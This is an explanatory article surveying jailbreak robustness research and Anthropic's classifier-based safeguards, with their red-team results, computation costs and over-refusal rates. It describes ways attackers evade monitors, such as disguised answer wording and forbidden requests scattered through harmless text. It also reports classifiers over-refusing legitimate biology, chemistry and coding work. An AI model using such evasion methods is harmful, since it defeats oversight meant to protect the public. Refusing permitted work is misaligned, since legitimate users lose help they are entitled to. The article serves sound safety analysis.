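In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing companies' safeguards, Davies reported that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance among leading commercial models (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed the large improvements to targeted investment, such as extra training and separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges. Newer models aren't always more resistant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models under the two types of attack that all three faced. These attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against Fable 5, 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 8.2% against Fable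 5.1, the newest.

### Typos, rewording and unfamiliar text

There is very little direct evidence on whether general and adversarial robustness are correlated in language models. Studies of typos and rewording rarely include attacks on the same models, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported a correlation between the two. The closest study, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024), tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the larger Mixtral 8x7B.

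Yang, Tab and colleagues tested whether methods that raise models' accuracy on adversarially altered text also raise it on unfamiliar text. They used two collections of altered text and two sets of text that they assumed to be unfamiliar to the models, one of product reviews and one of medical diagnoses. They ran each model with and without methods for cleaning up the input. One method inspects the text for suspicious parts and corrects them, and the other rewrites the text to resemble a set of examples.

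The relation was roughly neutral for the smaller Llama, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral. Each benchmark contributed only three or four scores per model. Yang, Tab and colleagues rescaled these so that the worst became 0 and the best became 1, which can make a trivial difference look as large as an important one. They then fitted a line through the rescaled scores and called its slope a correlation coefficient. They describe the results as inconclusive and note that poor performance on a single benchmark strongly affected the negative result. One of the scores looks like a misprint. The smaller Llama's accuracy on diagnoses rises from 14% to 60% with rewriting, but its recall, which equals accuracy everywhere else in that table, is 16%.

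As with image classifiers, the result depends on what is compared. Without any clean-up method, Mixtral scored higher than the smaller Llama on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness rise together across models. Comparing clean-up methods within one model shows no consistent relationship. The attacks were designed only to cause wrong answers to harmless questions, so the study provides no evidence about jailbreaks.

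Indirect evidence comes from checking whether the same changes improve both kinds of robustness. Increasing model size doesn't reliably improve either. *LANTERN* (2026) found that larger models didn't consistently cope better with typos or altered answer choices. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded benchmark questions while preserving their meaning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, larger models lost more accuracy. The correlation between size and loss was 0.84 when the vocabulary changed and 0.72 when the sentence structure changed. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, larger models lost less accuracy when the sentence structure changed, with a correlation of −0.79. The MMLU result may be partly because weak models that are already close to guessing have little accuracy to lose.

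Reasoning is a better candidate for a shared cause of both kinds of robustness. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how changes such as typos and paraphrases affect scores, found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust on most benchmarks. Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning generally improved the accuracy of a version of o1 that accepts images, both on the difficult but unaltered photographs of ImageNet-A and on the attacked images of Attack-Bard. However, McDonald and colleagues found that reasoning raised the 90-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by 5 points on clean images but by only half a point on attacked ones.

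## Refusals and running costs in deployed language-model safeguards

Longer reasoning and safety training change how a language model itself responds to an attack. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers that block forbidden requests and answers. These classifiers increase refusals and computation, whereas robust image classifiers lose accuracy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published measurements of both increases for several versions of such a system, partly from real traffic.

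### The first system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system with two classifiers, each a language model fine-tuned for the task. The input classifier reads the user's request. After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

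The training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model writes requests and answers on each subject, and further steps translate, reword or recast them as known jailbreaks. Anthropic sets the thresholds by how many harmless requests it is willing to block, and adding examples of permitted subjects improved robustness by over 40%.

A low threshold stops more attacks but also causes more over-refusal. Anthropic's prototype, which was built for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic then paid people to red-team the prototype, meaning to attack it to find its weaknesses. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions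 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

Later versions used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. One that covered the same weapons blocked about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The most quoted figures come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested a different system from the one with these small increases in refusals and computation.

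For a week in February 2025, Anthropic also let the public attack a version that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 people who got past at least one of its eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Both figures are rough. The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic calls it statistically insignificant, but classifiers of this kind can only add refusals, so only the size of the rise is in doubt. If the 19 cases are independent, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Sharma and colleagues estimated the extra computation from Anthropic's prices per token. In their sample of real traffic, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so reading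 the input accounts for some 97% of the extra cost.

Refusal rates also vary widely between tests. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. When Sharma and colleagues held robustness fixed, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions. A developer can therefore reduce refusals by using more computation, which makes the refusal rate and the amount of computation hard to interpret separately.

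### Three changes that reduced the computation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began with a weakness of the two-classifier design. The output classifier couldn't see the request, so attackers could have the model answer in disguised wording that made sense only when read with the request. They could also get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. Such tricks also make the model's answers less accurate for the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

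The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then, as the model writes its answer, reads the two together. This made disguises harder to use, but it took about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers because a larger model had to check the answers.

The next change was a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that makes the final decision. The small classifier's threshold can be low because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. If the large one uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, about 77% of which goes to the small classifier. Newer, more efficient classifiers saved more compute than the cascade did, accounting for a threefold reduction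 out of a 5.4-fold total.

Cunningham and colleagues say OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, but they give no refusal rates or running costs for it. OpenAI's first stage screens for sensitive topics such as biology, whereas Anthropic's screens for attempted jailbreaks.

Since most of the remaining cost came from the small classifier, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. While a language model processes a token, it computes a long list of internal values called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability of harm:

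$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^\top \psi_t + b\right)$$

Here ψ_t is the activations from all the model's layers at token t, W is the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the weighted sum is the only extra work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this sum takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

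Training the probe is awkward because it has to score every token, but each label describes a whole exchange. If two exchanges open with the same words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so a harmless opening gets little weight. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm.

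In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to make its decision. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe combined with a classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, which suggests the probe picks up signs of harm that the classifier misses.

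### What the headline savings compare

The 2026 paper tests all four designs, including Anthropic's updated version of the original pair. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least six of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computation (original pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production queries refused |
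|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's "40-fold" saving is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any design in the table. Relative to the original pair, the saving is still about 29-fold.

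Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computation at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The percentage depends on the guarded model, because the same classifier adds a smaller share to a model that takes more computation to run. Anthropic tried the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which takes less computation than Opus 4.0, so the percentage there would probably be higher.

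The same announcement says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals across 5,000 conversations, with classifiers for chemical weapons only. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of traffic. A conversation can contain many queries, so if a typical one had five, each flagged independently, about 0.25% of conversations would contain a flagged query.

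In the table's fairer comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic had already tightened the limit on false alarms for its updated version of the original pair, so much of the apparent improvement since 2025 doesn't come from the new design. The final system refused more queries than the cascade, though the two guarded different models.

The next table converts the published rates into counts, treating every request a classifier blocked as harmless. This slightly overstates over-refusal, since some must have been real attacks.

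| System | Published rate | Refusals per million harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| 2025 revision, same weapons | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2025 revision, chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | 3,800 |
| Original pair, as updated for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 730 |
| 2026 probe and classifier | 0.050% | 500 |

For most users, 500 refusals in a million requests is negligible. But if working chemists and biologists sent 1% of those requests and received all the refusals, they would have 500 of their 10,000 requests refused, or 5%. Some concentration of this kind is likely, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real traffic without acting on the results, so it doesn't reflect how people would change their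 requests after a refusal.

The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it costs less to run. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. However, if it were as easy to break as the original pair, a gap this large between their results would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The rules also changed between campaigns, with new questions, larger rewards and more guidance for participants.

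A bounty programme can also miss attacks. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak that made the cascade answer in as much detail as an unguarded model, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and chose the questions and the grading method. All the questions concerned weapons of mass destruction, so the tests did not measure protection against fraud, harassment or other misuse.

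### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers, which cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, the system notifies the user and switches to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. The user therefore usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Anthropic reported that this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries.

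Outside testers saw a higher rate on harder material. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 and another that counted each refusal as a failure.

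The overall score depends heavily on whether tasks that trigger the classifiers go to a weaker model or are refused. Suppose the stronger model solves 80% of tasks, the weaker one solves 70%, and 8% of tasks trigger the classifiers regardless of difficulty. Switching models lowers the overall score by 0.8 percentage points, while refusing lowers it by 6.4.

Biologists were affected most at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic described the permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Much of the original disruption therefore came from a crude classifier and wasn't necessary for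 protection. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no attack success rates for either version.

After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but does not give the size of the increase. The company deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide margin because the model is better at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than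 those of the less capable Opus 5.

Anthropic initially hid one Fable 5 safeguard, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible.

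According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users pay for requests that the biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block, even if the block comes before any output. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that false alarms are rarest in these categories. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks before any output are free. In either case, the user pays separately for the weaker model's answer.

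Better classifiers can't prevent every refusal of legitimate work, because a security professional testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may send the same request. Anthropic notes that the difference lies in who is asking and with what authorisation. It therefore gives some vetted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.
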